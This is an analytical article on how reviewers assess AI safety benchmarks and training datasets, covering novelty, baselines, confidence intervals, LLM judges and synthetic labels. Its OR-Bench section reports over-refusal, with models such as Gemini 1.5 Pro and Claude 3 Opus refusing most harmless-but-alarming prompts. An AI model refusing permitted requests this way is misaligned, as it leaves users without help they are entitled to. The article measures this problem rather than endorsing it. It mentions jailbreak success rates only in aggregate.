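**DataEnvGym (ICLR 2025)** is a set of environments in which an AI agent generates training data for a "student" model, deciding what to produce next based on the student's errors. Its four reviewers gave ratings of 5, 6, 6 and 8, according to a copy of the reviews on Hugging Face. The reviewer who gave the 8 listed "Novel Problem" as the first strength. Another praised the "novel and insightful perspective" of treating data generation as a series of decisions. A third valued the infrastructure for later research.

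The paper's parts were mostly familiar, since reinforcement learning has long used such environments and language models were already producing training data. No reviewer dismissed it as a recombination, probably because the parts together posed a problem that was new to them, though the reviewer who gave a 5 listed four missing papers on algorithms that use feedback from training to create the next environment. The most favourable reviewer showed the same preference for algorithms when criticising the experiments, asking for more sophisticated agents and a comparison with existing methods.

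**Gym4ReaL (ICLR 2026)** is also a benchmark of environments. One reviewer was not convinced that the environments "fill known gaps in benchmark coverage" and called the contribution "not well differentiated from prior work". Sternlicht and colleagues selected it as a low-novelty paper, which means that ICLR rejected it, its average rating was at most 3.5, and most of its reviewers disputed its originality.

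The PhD student and Claude disagreed on three comments, including the one about gaps, which Claude counted as a criticism of novelty and the student did not. Either reading is defensible. A reviewer can still find an algorithm useful when it is not new, but a benchmark that fills no gap is likely to seem both unoriginal and unnecessary. Authors who receive this objection therefore have to explain what earlier benchmarks fail to test and why it needs testing.

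**Multi-Sample Preference Optimization (ICLR 2026)** extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The new version compares groups of answers, so it can train for properties such as diversity, which a single answer cannot have. Pangram has published the four reviews and classified three as fully human-written and one as lightly edited by AI, so the disagreement between them probably comes from the human reviewers.

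One reviewer called the method "the natural application of DPO" to the problem and gave it a 2. Another wrote that the step from single answers to groups was "expected algebra rather than a new learning principle" and gave it a 4. A third praised a "novel formulation" but also gave a 4, mainly because of missing experiments. The highest rating, a 6, came from a reviewer who considered the novelty only moderate but found the problem relevant and the case studies interesting. The reviewers disagreed about novelty even for an algorithm, where its meaning should be clearest, and those who saw more novelty did not consistently give higher ratings.

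### The crowding problem

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks. Because so many already exist, a reviewer can reasonably ask what a new one adds.

Reviewers have a strong case for insisting that researchers explain what a new benchmark adds. Developers will run only some of the available benchmarks, and if every paper tests models on its own set of prompts, nobody can compare the results. Users also learn little from a benchmark that ranks models in the same order as an existing one, for the same reasons. Nor do more benchmarks guarantee wider coverage. SORRY-Bench sorted the prompts from ten earlier datasets into its 44 topics and found them very unevenly distributed. Without pressure to do something different, researchers could go on adding prompts to the popular topics for years. SocialHarmBench and LJ-Bench both justify their work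 by pointing to harms that earlier tests had neglected, and the researchers may have looked for those harms partly because they expected reviewers to ask about novelty.

A safety test can become less useful even if nobody made a mistake. *Jailbreak Distillation* argues that fixed benchmarks become saturated and their prompts end up in training data, after which a good score may no longer mean much. The remedy is to replace the prompts regularly while testing for the same risks. A good update is therefore deliberately unoriginal, so a reviewer looking for a new topic or method will not find one.

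Old tests can also contain errors that people notice only when they test the same thing again. The research organisation FAR.AI built the jailbreak dataset *ClearHarm* partly because some developers' rules allow models to answer many of the questions in earlier benchmarks. *ClearHarm* uses unambiguously harmful requests, such as help with chemical or biological weapons.

Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 400 questions are of this ambiguous kind. Two models refuse all 340 clearly harmful questions, but the first answers the 60 ambiguous ones and the second refuses them. The first model gets a failure rate of 15% and the second gets 0%, although they are equally safe on the clearly harmful questions and the first is more helpful. Removing the 60 questions would correct this error, but the corrected benchmark would cover no new risk, use no new method and be smaller than the original.

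Rechecking existing benchmarks can change what researchers believe about models. *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (2026) used human annotators to review social reasoning benchmarks, then tested models on cleaned versions. Changes in scores often came from variations in wording rather than better reasoning, which casts doubt on earlier claims based on those scores. The paper appeared in the findings volume of an ACL conference, so replication can be published, at least when it overturns earlier results.

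Authors have less to gain from maintaining a benchmark than from publishing a new one. racinkc1 (2025) reported in a short forum post, *Expanding HarmBench*, that the makers of HarmBench, a well-known test of harmful requests, were not planning a follow-up but were happy for others to extend it. This is one anecdote, and the makers may have had many reasons. But if reviewers count only what is new, a research group that has already published a benchmark gets little credit for repairing it.

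Both sides have a point, and a reviewer can respect both by asking for new information instead of a new subject. For an updated benchmark, this would mean running the same models on the old and new versions and reporting what changed. *Jailbreak Distillation* suggests a useful measure, separability, which is how well a benchmark distinguishes between models. If ten models get nearly the same score on the old version but their scores spread out on the new one, the update has a clear purpose even though its topics are the same. The NeurIPS E&D track counts exposing a failure of existing practice as originality, which would support such a paper, but an ICLR author has to rely on the reviewers to see it that way.

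This would still leave out replications that find nothing wrong. If a team rebuilds a popular refusal benchmark with new prompts and the models rank in the same order, that is good news for people who rely on the benchmark, but the paper reports no new risk, method or failure. If conferences publish only replications that overturn earlier results, readers will conclude that safety benchmarks are less reliable than they are.

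## Baselines, model coverage and statistical strength

Reviewers at ICLR complain about missing comparisons almost as readily as about novelty. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the strengths and weaknesses listed in reviews from 2024 and 2025. The most common concerns about experiments were weak or insufficient baselines, too few datasets, missing ablations (tests that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes) and poor reproducibility. When they used these categories to predict ratings, criticism of experiments was the second-strongest predictor, after criticism of novelty. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that requests for more experiments became more common between the 2020–2022 conferences and ICLR 2027, while complaints about clarity fell from 24% to 10% of all criticisms.

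These figures cover every kind of paper. The natural baseline for a new algorithm is the best existing algorithm for the same task, but a dataset has no such obvious baseline.

### Which comparison a paper needs

For training data, the baseline is a rival dataset of the same size, used to train the same model with the same settings. Suppose a model trained on 50,000 new preference pairs gives fewer harmful answers than the same model trained on an older set of 10,000. The new pairs may be better, or there may just be more of them. Training on a random 10,000 of the new pairs would separate the two explanations. Researchers should also repeat each run with different random seeds, because two runs on identical data produce slightly different models.

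One reviewer of DataEnvGym, a testbed for agents that generate training data, asked for a baseline that picks examples at random from a pool of existing data. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell whether the student model improved because the agent chose well or because any extra data would have helped.

A benchmark is not used to train models, so a benchmark paper needs other comparisons. Running the same models on an earlier benchmark shows whether the new one ranks them differently. Testing both weak and strong models shows whether the benchmark can distinguish them. Human scores indicate what is achievable, and scores from trivial methods such as guessing provide a baseline. Guessing gets 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options.

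The trivial score matters even more for safety benchmarks, because a program that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. Some benchmarks check for this by including harmless tasks, which an incompetent agent would fail along with the harmful ones. Princeton HAL's *AgentHarm Benchmark*, a page on a leaderboard for AI agents, explains that each harmful task in AgentHarm has a benign counterpart. *SafeArena*, by Tur, Meade and colleagues, likewise tests web agents on 250 harmful and 250 safe tasks.

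Whether a request for more baselines is sound depends on the paper. A preference dataset paper has a real gap if its experiments include no rival dataset. A benchmark paper doesn't need to test a new defence, and under the NeurIPS E&D rules it need not beat any baseline. Asking for results on the newest closed models makes sense for a benchmark, but a training dataset can be used to train those models only if their developer offers that service.

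The reviews of MedFuzz, an ICLR 2025 submission, show how the right comparison depends on the claim. MedFuzz alters medical exam questions to see whether models still answer correctly, and claims that the changes would not mislead a clinician. Three of the four reviewers wanted better evidence that the correct answers stayed the same, and two of them suggested involving human experts. MedFuzz already included tests of seven models, and testing another would not have provided that evidence.

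The number of models a benchmark paper needs also depends on its claim. A paper about "current models" should include recent ones from several developers, whereas a paper about a scoring error may need only two. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, proposes a standard for reporting which model version researchers tested and how they elicited its abilities, including the prompts and tools they used. Reporting these details helps because a list of leading models goes out of date quickly. Andriushchenko and colleagues first posted the AgentHarm paper in October 2024 and revised it in April 2025, and a model that was new in October could easily have had a successor by April.

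### What 450 prompts can show

Suppose a benchmark has 450 prompts and a model gives harmful answers to 30% of them. Score each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. If the true rate is *p*, one score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 here. The average of *n* independent scores has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the square root of this is the standard error:

√(0.21 / 450) = 0.0216, or 2.16 percentage points.

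With this many prompts, the average is roughly normally distributed, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate in about 95% of samples. The margin is 1.96 × 2.16 = 4.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 25.8% to 34.2%.

Suppose a second model with a similar rate answers a separate sample of 450 prompts. The variance of the difference between the two rates is the sum of their variances, so the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.21 / 450), or 3.06 points, and the margin of error is 6.0 points.

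Most benchmarks give every model the same prompts, which usually makes comparisons more precise. Some prompts elicit harmful answers from almost any model and others from almost none, and neither sort affects the gap between two models. Let *b* be the share of prompts on which only the first model gives a harmful answer, and *c* the share on which only the second does. The gap is *b* − *c*, with standard error

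√([*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / *n*).

If the models have rates of 30% and 26% and differ on 10% of the prompts, then *b* is 7% and *c* is 3%. The standard error is 1.48 points and the margin of error is 2.9 points, about half what it would be with separate samples.

The table applies these formulas to an invented leaderboard. It compares a model that gives harmful answers 30% of the time with four others, and all figures after the first column are in percentage points.

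| Other model's rate | Gap | Margin, separate prompts | Margin, same prompts, models differ on 20% | Margin, same prompts, models differ on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 2 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 26% | 4 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 24% | 6 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 22% | 8 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

A gap can be distinguished from noise if it is larger than its margin. The 2-point gap never is, and the 4-point gap is only if the models differ on few prompts. The 6-point and 8-point gaps exceed their margins in every column, though the 6-point gap barely does with separate prompts. Readers cannot work out the paired margins from the two rates alone, so authors have to report them or release the score for each prompt. Checking whether the models' separate intervals overlap is not enough, because the intervals for 30% and 26% overlap even when the paired gap is well outside its margin.

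A long leaderboard should be read with more caution because it involves more comparisons. Ten models make 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs would show a statistically significant difference at the 95% level by chance, even if all ten models were equally safe.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. GPT-4o completed 34.7% of SafeArena's 250 harmful tasks and Qwen-2 completed 27.3%, a gap of 7.4 points. If the two models had worked on separate samples of tasks, the margin of error would be 8.1 points and the gap would not be statistically significant. Because they worked on the same tasks, the gap is significant if their outcomes differed on fewer than about 36% of them. That is quite likely, but confirming it requires each model's results on individual tasks.

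All these formulas assume that the prompts are independent, and many safety benchmarks contain several versions of each. AgentHarm has 110 base tasks, which Andriushchenko and colleagues expanded to 440 with augmentations. If *m* is the number of versions of each task and *r* the correlation between their results, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Suppose a benchmark has 440 tasks, made up of four versions each of 110 original tasks. If results for versions of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the benchmark is as precise as one with 176 independent tasks. At a harmful rate of 30%, its margin of error is 6.8 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for 440 independent tasks. If the versions always gave the same result, the margin would be 8.6 points. A reviewer who wants a larger sample should ask for new tasks, because further rewordings add much less precision.

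The normal approximation also fails when the harmful rate is close to zero, which is where developers want it to be. If a model gives no harmful answers to 450 prompts, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. Yet a model with a true rate of 0.7%, or 7,000 harmful answers per million similar requests, would have about a 5% chance of that result. With 110 prompts, a model with a true rate of 2.7% would have the same chance. Exact methods avoid this error, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a position paper whose title warns against using the approximation below "a few hundred datapoints".

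### What published benchmarks report

Most benchmark papers do not include any of these calculations. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers on language model benchmarks, published between 2018 and 2024 at leading machine learning and language conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, while 35.2% compared their benchmark with similar ones and 32.4% included a human baseline.

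All 445 papers had passed peer review, so reviewers either did not ask for statistics or accepted the papers without them. The percentages are approximate because people who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. They also do not show that most published differences are wrong, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out about the 16% figure. For example, a 20-point gap on 450 prompts is real even if no one calculated its margin of error.

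*BetterBench*, an earlier audit by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), found the same weakness in commonly used benchmarks. It scored 24 benchmarks on 46 good practices, giving 15 points for each practice a benchmark fully met and 10 for each it partly met. The average score for reporting statistical significance was 5.62. The developers of 14 benchmarks had neither run the same model several times nor reported significance or uncertainty.

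Repeated runs show how much a score changes because a model answers the same prompt differently each time, while the margins above mainly show how much it could change with a different sample of prompts. Running 450 prompts ten times reduces the first kind of error but leaves most of the second. Reuel and colleagues also advise developers to design benchmarks that can reliably detect an improvement of 1%. If this means one percentage point, a margin that small at a harmful rate of 30% requires about 16,000 prompts per model when each model gets a separate sample. When the models get the same prompts and differ on 10% of them, it requires about 3,800, which is still more than most teams could write and check by hand.

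*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that they, too, typically reported a single number without a confidence interval. Yet 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, the easiest kind of score to compute an interval for. Although 94% of the benchmarks acknowledged uncertainty, they mostly did so in disclaimers, which don't help a reader decide whether one model is safer than another.

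The NeurIPS paper checklist, reproduced in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), tells authors to answer "yes" on statistics only if they report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They should also explain what variation the error bars capture and how they calculated them. But the NeurIPS *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) remind reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection. The guidelines also tell reviewers to assess statistical soundness in papers about metrics and evaluation methods, but do not mention it in the advice on benchmarks. A benchmark paper without confidence intervals can therefore be accepted if no reviewer objects.

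Reviewers sometimes question a paper's statistical evidence. One DataEnvGym reviewer asked for repeated runs and confidence intervals because performance seemed to vary a lot. Two MedFuzz reviewers objected that the paper reported significance for only a handful of selected cases, and a third asked how the test behaved across the whole dataset.

Even a correct confidence interval covers only sampling error, not mistakes in the tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated check of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, which flagged major problems in 25.7% of all tasks and 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks, the highest share of any field. The auditing system may be wrong about some tasks. But if the true share is close to that, checking a sample of the tasks may be more useful than testing more models, since a flawed task gives misleading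 results for every model.

### What the requests cost

Confidence intervals take little extra work, because authors already have the score for each prompt. Running another model on short prompts is usually cheap. Kargaran and colleagues spent $500 in total on the models that labelled reviews and replies for thousands of papers. Agent benchmarks cost more, since each task can take many model calls.

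Training comparisons are much more expensive. Comparing two datasets on two base models with three random seeds takes 12 training runs, and every further rival dataset adds six. If a reviewer also wants a larger model, each of those runs costs more. Human baselines also take money and time, particularly when the participants must be doctors or other specialists.

Most academics cannot meet some reviewer requests, whatever their budget. They generally cannot test a frontier model before its release or with its safeguards switched off, and a developer may withdraw an old model before they can repeat a run. Researchers who work at or partner with the large AI companies have fewer of these problems.

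Short deadlines add to the advantage of well-equipped groups. A group with idle computers can run a missing baseline within a week, while one that shares a cluster may still be waiting for its turn. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon et al., 2025) found that at ICLR from 2017 to 2025, faster and longer replies went with higher acceptance rates for papers with low or borderline scores, though this may be partly because better papers attract objections that are easier to answer.

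Late requests for experiments are worse, because authors cannot meet them however much compute they have. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) describes a case where two reviewers opposed a paper over missing experiments but requested specific ones only after the deadline for the authors' reply. Another reviewer saw merit in the suggestions but objected that the two had raised them improperly.

Reuel and colleagues warn that strictly applying some of their own criteria, such as involving domain experts, could disadvantage researchers with fewer resources and connections. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* raises a similar concern about its recommendations. Neither measures how many papers fail for this reason. Small university teams are probably most at risk, including those building safety data for languages that large companies neglect.

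Authors in these groups can narrow their claims to what they have the resources to test, since lowering the standard of evidence for them would not help people who use their data. A team that has trained only one small open model on its dataset can claim an improvement for that model and leave larger models to others. A reviewer can then check whether the comparison supports the narrower claim, and ask for a larger training run only if the authors want to claim more.

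## Synthetic prompts, model-written labels and LLM judges

Research groups that cannot pay many annotators can use language models for much of the work. Synthetic data means prompts, answers or labels written by a model rather than by people. Models can write prompts, label data or act as judges, and reviewers have a different reason to worry about each.

| What the model does | What can go wrong | What the authors can show |
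|---|---|---|
| Writes prompts | The prompts are too alike, or some are not what their label says | Similarity measures, and a human audit of a random sample |
| Writes or ranks answers | Models trained on the data inherit the labelling model's tastes and mistakes | Agreement with human labels, and tests on human-labelled data |
| Scores results | The score favours answers like the scoring model's own | Agreement with people, and a second judge from another developer |

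If one model does all three jobs, a high score may show only that the model agrees with itself.

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. It describes a trend towards fully synthetic datasets, which make up 21 of the 102 released since 2023. Researchers most often used a version of GPT-3.5 to write them. Problems in a generated dataset can also spread, because 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their prompts from older datasets.

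Prompts that aren't synthetic are usually written by hand rather than collected from users. About half of the 144 datasets are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few contain natural conversations with models. A handful of researchers can also write prompts that are too alike, so reviewers have reason to ask for evidence of variety in both hand-written and synthetic datasets.

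### Measuring agreement with people

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or labels other models' answers. To check a judge, researchers have people label a sample of the same answers. Suppose people read 1,000 answers and mark 100 as unsafe. The judge flags 60 answers, including 40 of the 100 that people marked.

| | People: unsafe | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 40 | 20 | 60 |
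| Judge: safe | 60 | 880 | 940 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The judge and the people agree on 40 + 880 = 920 answers, so the raw agreement is 92%, but a judge that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *p*<sub>o</sub> be the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected if the judge had assigned its 60 flags at random. Then

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

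People call 10% of the answers unsafe and the judge calls 6% unsafe. By chance, both would say "unsafe" for 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.006 of the answers and "safe" for 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.846. Adding these gives *p*<sub>e</sub> = 0.852, so

κ = (0.92 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852) = 0.068 / 0.148 ≈ 0.46.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that never flags anything would get a kappa of 0.

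For a safety benchmark, the miss rate matters more than either figure. This judge misses 60 of the 100 unsafe answers, and the benchmark would report a harmful rate of 6% instead of 10%. It would also understate differences between models. Because the judge catches 40% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2.2% of safe ones, a true gap of 10 percentage points between two models would shrink to about 3.8.

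The ranking can be wrong if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers 10% of the time, but the judge catches 40% of the first model's and 60% of the second's. If false alarms add 2 percentage points to each, the benchmark reports 6% for the first and 8% for the second. This could happen if the first model writes harmful answers in a style the judge tends to rate well, perhaps because the judge and the first model come from the same developer. Reviewers can therefore reasonably ask for the judge's error rates on each model as well as its overall error rate.

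The human-labelled sample also has to include enough unsafe answers. If researchers check 100 random answers, 10 are unsafe and the judge misses 6 of those 10, the margin of error on its 60% miss rate is about 30 percentage points. Researchers can include more answers from prompts that often elicit harm, but they should then report misses and false alarms separately, because raw agreement and kappa both depend on the share of unsafe answers in the sample.

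### Generated prompts in OR-Bench

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tests for over-refusal, refusing a request that the model could safely answer. An earlier test, XSTest, had 250 hand-written prompts, and newer models such as Llama-3-70b answered nearly all of them. OR-Bench has 80,000 model-generated prompts, and ICML published the paper in 2025.

They built the dataset in three steps:

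1. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories.
2. After removing duplicates, the researchers had the same model rewrite each request as five prompts that sound harmful but are not.
3. GPT-4-turbo, Llama-3-70b and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on whether each prompt was safe, and the majority decided.

Another model then answered each prompt that lost the vote, and the prompt still went into the benchmark if the judges considered the answer safe. This keeps harmless prompts that contain an alarming word, but it can also let in harmful ones, because a weak model can give a harmless answer to a harmful question.

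To check for variety, the researchers measured how similar the prompts were in meaning. Unrelated prompts score close to 0, while a question about killing mosquitoes and one about killing bedbugs score 0.77. The average for the full dataset was 0.55. This suggests that the prompts are related but not near-copies, though it doesn't show that users would ask them.

The more serious question is whether the "safe" prompts are safe. The three-model vote was right 93% of the time, compared with 94% for human experts. These experts were the authors and other researchers familiar with the guidelines. But the vote labelled 16% of toxic prompts as safe, compared with 8% for the experts.

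The published rates imply that about a quarter of the prompts in this check were toxic, which gives a kappa of about 0.81. If 10% had been toxic, the same error rates would have produced higher accuracy (94.8%) but a lower kappa (0.73).

Cui, Chiang and colleagues argue that letting 16% of toxic prompts through does little damage because fewer than 10% of the generated prompts were toxic. If 100 of 1,000 prompts were toxic, 16 toxic and 864 safe prompts would pass, so 1.8% of the benchmark (16/880) would be toxic. For 80,000 prompts, that is at most about 1,450 toxic ones.

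This is reassuring for the full dataset but not for its hard subset, which consists of about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. Models refuse toxic prompts more often than safe ones, so selecting refused prompts also selects the toxic ones that the judges mistakenly passed as safe. If only 200 of those 1,450 toxic prompts ended up in the hard subset, models would be right to refuse about a fifth of it. A human audit of the hard subset is therefore much more useful than an audit of a random sample of the 80,000.

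The judges were also among the 32 models tested, which raises a concern about circular evaluation. But being a judge did not guarantee a good score: Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the judges, refused 88% of the hard prompts. The choice of judges is a subtler problem, because the benchmark measures whether models can tell safe prompts from harmful ones, and that choice affected which prompts counted as safe. The researchers rejected Claude 3 Opus as a judge because it was overly conservative and agreed less with the others, and it then refused 91% of the hard prompts. Its exclusion is defensible, since the remaining judges were nearly as accurate as the experts, but it still influenced the standard against which Claude 3 Opus was tested.

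*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark for over-refusal in image-generation models, offers a way to make this choice explicit. Its framework can generate test prompts for a policy that the user specifies, so two developers with different rules could each test their models against their own. The NeurIPS D&B track accepted the paper in 2025, so using generated prompts did not prevent publication there either.

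### GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built *UltraFeedback*, a preference dataset with labels from GPT-4. They gathered 63,967 instructions from six existing datasets and, for each one, collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then scored the 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

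To make the scores consistent, the researchers gave GPT-4 a written description of what each score meant, showed it all four answers to an instruction at once, and required a reason for every score. GPT-4 also critiqued each answer on its own and gave it an overall score. The separate scores were more useful than the overall score for predicting human preferences on one of four test sets, and about as good on the others.

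GPT-4 was one of the 17 models, so it sometimes graded its own answers. The researchers combined its labels with three datasets of human preferences to train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and used that to train a chatbot. This training raised the chatbot's average win rate against its rivals on three tests from 52.9% to 69.7%, but the judge in those tests was GPT-4, which had also supplied some of the answers and many of the labels used to train the reward model.

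The best evidence against circularity comes from tests on four datasets labelled by people, which were scored without GPT-4. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback picked the answer people preferred 66.8% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the best earlier open model with results on all four datasets and 50% for guessing.

The researchers also had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, 100 of them from UltraFeedback itself. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time on whether the first answer won, tied or lost. The students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. If chance agreement is one third, agreement corrected for chance is about 0.40 between GPT-4 and the students and 0.34 among the students.

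GPT-4 could therefore replace a student about as well as another student could. That supports using it to save money, but it also shows how subjective these comparisons are. A reviewer who asks for 90% agreement on such a task is asking for more than people achieve. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the three students more often, 68.6% of the time, probably because a majority vote removes some individual quirks.

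As a further check, the researchers used Claude 3 Sonnet as a second judge. The table shows the percentage of times each judge preferred the answers from the researchers' models on the 266 pairs for which at least two students agreed.

| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 67.3 |
| Claude 3 | 95.1 | 59.6 | 73.5 | 76.1 |
| People | 78.5 | 68.1 | 46.3 | 64.3 |

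The averages for GPT-4 and people are close, but partly because errors cancel out. GPT-4 was 15 points more favourable than people on UltraChat and 11 points less favourable on Evol-Instruct. Claude 3 was more favourable than GPT-4 on all three tests, so the result does not come from GPT-4 preferring models trained on its own labels. But Claude 3 was even further from people on UltraChat, and a second judge can't rule out a mistake that both models make, even if it can rule out bias in one of them. Each test also had fewer than 100 pairs, so the individual figures are imprecise.

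UltraFeedback appeared as a poster at ICML 2024, a year before that conference began publishing its reviews. The first version, *UltraFeedback* (2023), had "High-quality Feedback" in its title, which the researchers changed to the more defensible "Scaled AI Feedback" for the ICML version. They must also have added the comparison with Claude 3 after the first version, because Anthropic did not release Claude 3 until 2024. Such a comparison helps answer an objection about circular evaluation, whether or not a reviewer raised one.

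None of this validates UltraFeedback as safety data. Cui, Yuan and colleagues did not deliberately include safety conversations, and they warn that models trained on the data could still behave harmfully if someone tried to make them.

### Shared labelling in PKU-SafeRLHF

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, divided the labelling between GPT-4 and people. Their dataset has 44,600 prompts, 77.6% of them written by models, and 265,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled for safety, type of harm and severity. In earlier work, including the BeaverTails dataset, they had found that human annotators labelled inconsistently even after extensive training. But models could not do the labelling alone, because they tended to refuse sensitive material.

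GPT-4 first labelled each answer and explained its reasoning. Annotators saw the label and explanation next to the answer and made the final decision. GPT-4 then inspected 20% of the finished labels, and if fewer than 80% passed, the whole batch went back to the annotators. A human quality team checked 10% of what remained, and the researchers did a final check. The researchers used GPT-4 as an inspector because the human quality team had become the main bottleneck.

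Raw agreement with GPT-4 ranged from 82.3% for the crowdworkers to 86.2% for the researchers, and the human groups agreed with each other about as often. The paper does not report kappa. If the 82.3% refers to the labels "safe" and "unsafe", kappa is about 0.64, because the dataset is 54% safe and 46% unsafe and chance agreement is only about 50%. That is higher than the kappa of 0.46 in the earlier example, where raw agreement was 92%.

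The high agreement in these figures may partly reflect GPT-4's influence on the annotators, who saw its label before choosing their own. Some will have accepted a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves, especially when tired. GPT-4 also inspected the labels, and batches that disagreed with it too often went back for relabelling.

A simple remedy is to have annotators label a random sample without seeing the model's answers, then compare their labels with the revised ones. A few hundred items would be enough to show a large effect, and labelling them costs far less than relabelling the dataset. Reviewers can fairly ask for this whenever people revise a model's labels.

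### Training on synthetic preferences

Agreement with people is only an indirect test of training data. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each of 14 preference datasets with DPO and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. The model trained on UltraFeedback had the highest average score, 61.0, up from 56.8 before training. The best dataset with human labels, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, reached 58.1.

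Size does not explain the gap. HH-RLHF was more than twice as large as UltraFeedback, and it scored 57.8 when the researchers cut it to the same size. Circular scoring may explain a little of the gap, because part of the instruction-following category comes from AlpacaEval, which uses a model as judge. Without that category, UltraFeedback's lead falls from 2.9 points to 2.1.

The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who labelled them. The closest match is between two versions of AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4's labels gave 56.9 and human labels gave 56.2. The version labelled by GPT-4 had twice as many examples, so even this small gap may not be due to the labels.

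UltraFeedback did less well on safety. Training on it raised the model's safety score only from 91.8 to 91.9, while training on HH-RLHF raised it to 93.1. But human labels did not always improve safety either. Training on votes by volunteers at Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, lowered the score to 67.3 with the 2023 data and 58.1 with the 2024 data. Ivison and colleagues infer that these volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers.

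Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that a model's safety depends heavily on the source of the answers it is trained on. They trained six small models on preference pairs built in different ways from the same 10,000 safety prompts. They then tried to make each model answer harmful requests, using 100 samples from the AdvBench test. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, as judged by GPT-4o.

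| Model | GPT-4o's answer preferred to the model's own | Best and worst answers from 11 models | Original human-labelled pairs | Best and worst of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53 | 25 | 22 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 30 | 27 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52 | 5 | 25 | 3 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66 | 30 | 35 | 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66 | 39 | 41 | 29 |

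In the second and fourth columns of figures, a reward model chose the best and worst answers. Pairing a stronger model's answer with the trained model's own was by far the worst of these methods for safety. With 100 samples, some of the smaller gaps, such as 30% against 27% for Qwen-2-7B, could easily be noise, but the gaps between the first and last columns are at least 29 points.

Synthetic data can still work well. The safest models learned from their own answers, ranked by another model, and did better than those trained on human-labelled pairs. The danger comes from mixing answers from different sources. Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from the trained model's own almost perfectly. A model trained on both can therefore satisfy the training objective by learning differences in style instead of what makes an answer safe.

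They could not identify which differences were responsible. In a similar set-up that used answers chosen by people instead of GPT-4o's, attacks succeeded 51% of the time. The rate was 49% with answer lengths matched, 60% with formatting marks removed, and 53% with relevance matched. A reviewer can still ask authors to run such a classifier on their pairs, since it takes little compute. Near-perfect separation is a warning sign, though pairs that were very hard to tell apart did not give the best results either.

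General benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers applied the same methods to UltraFeedback's prompts, each model's average scores on five general tests stayed within two percentage points of each other. A paper that presents safety training data therefore needs separate safety tests.

The study also relies on an LLM judge, GPT-4o, which rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Any bias GPT-4o has towards its own answers probably does not explain the main result, because it should have made the models trained on those answers look safer, and they looked less safe.

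But for some models, the results differ from GPT-4o's ratings when success is measured by searching the answers for keywords. For Llama-2-7B, the keyword search gives success rates of 64% after training on GPT-4o's answers and 66% after training on the model's own, while GPT-4o's ratings give 53% and 10%. Keyword searches often count any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if it is harmless, so GPT-4o's ratings are probably more accurate. Comparing both measures with human labels for a few hundred of the answers would show how much more accurate they are.

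## Whether the data or the score means anything outside the paper

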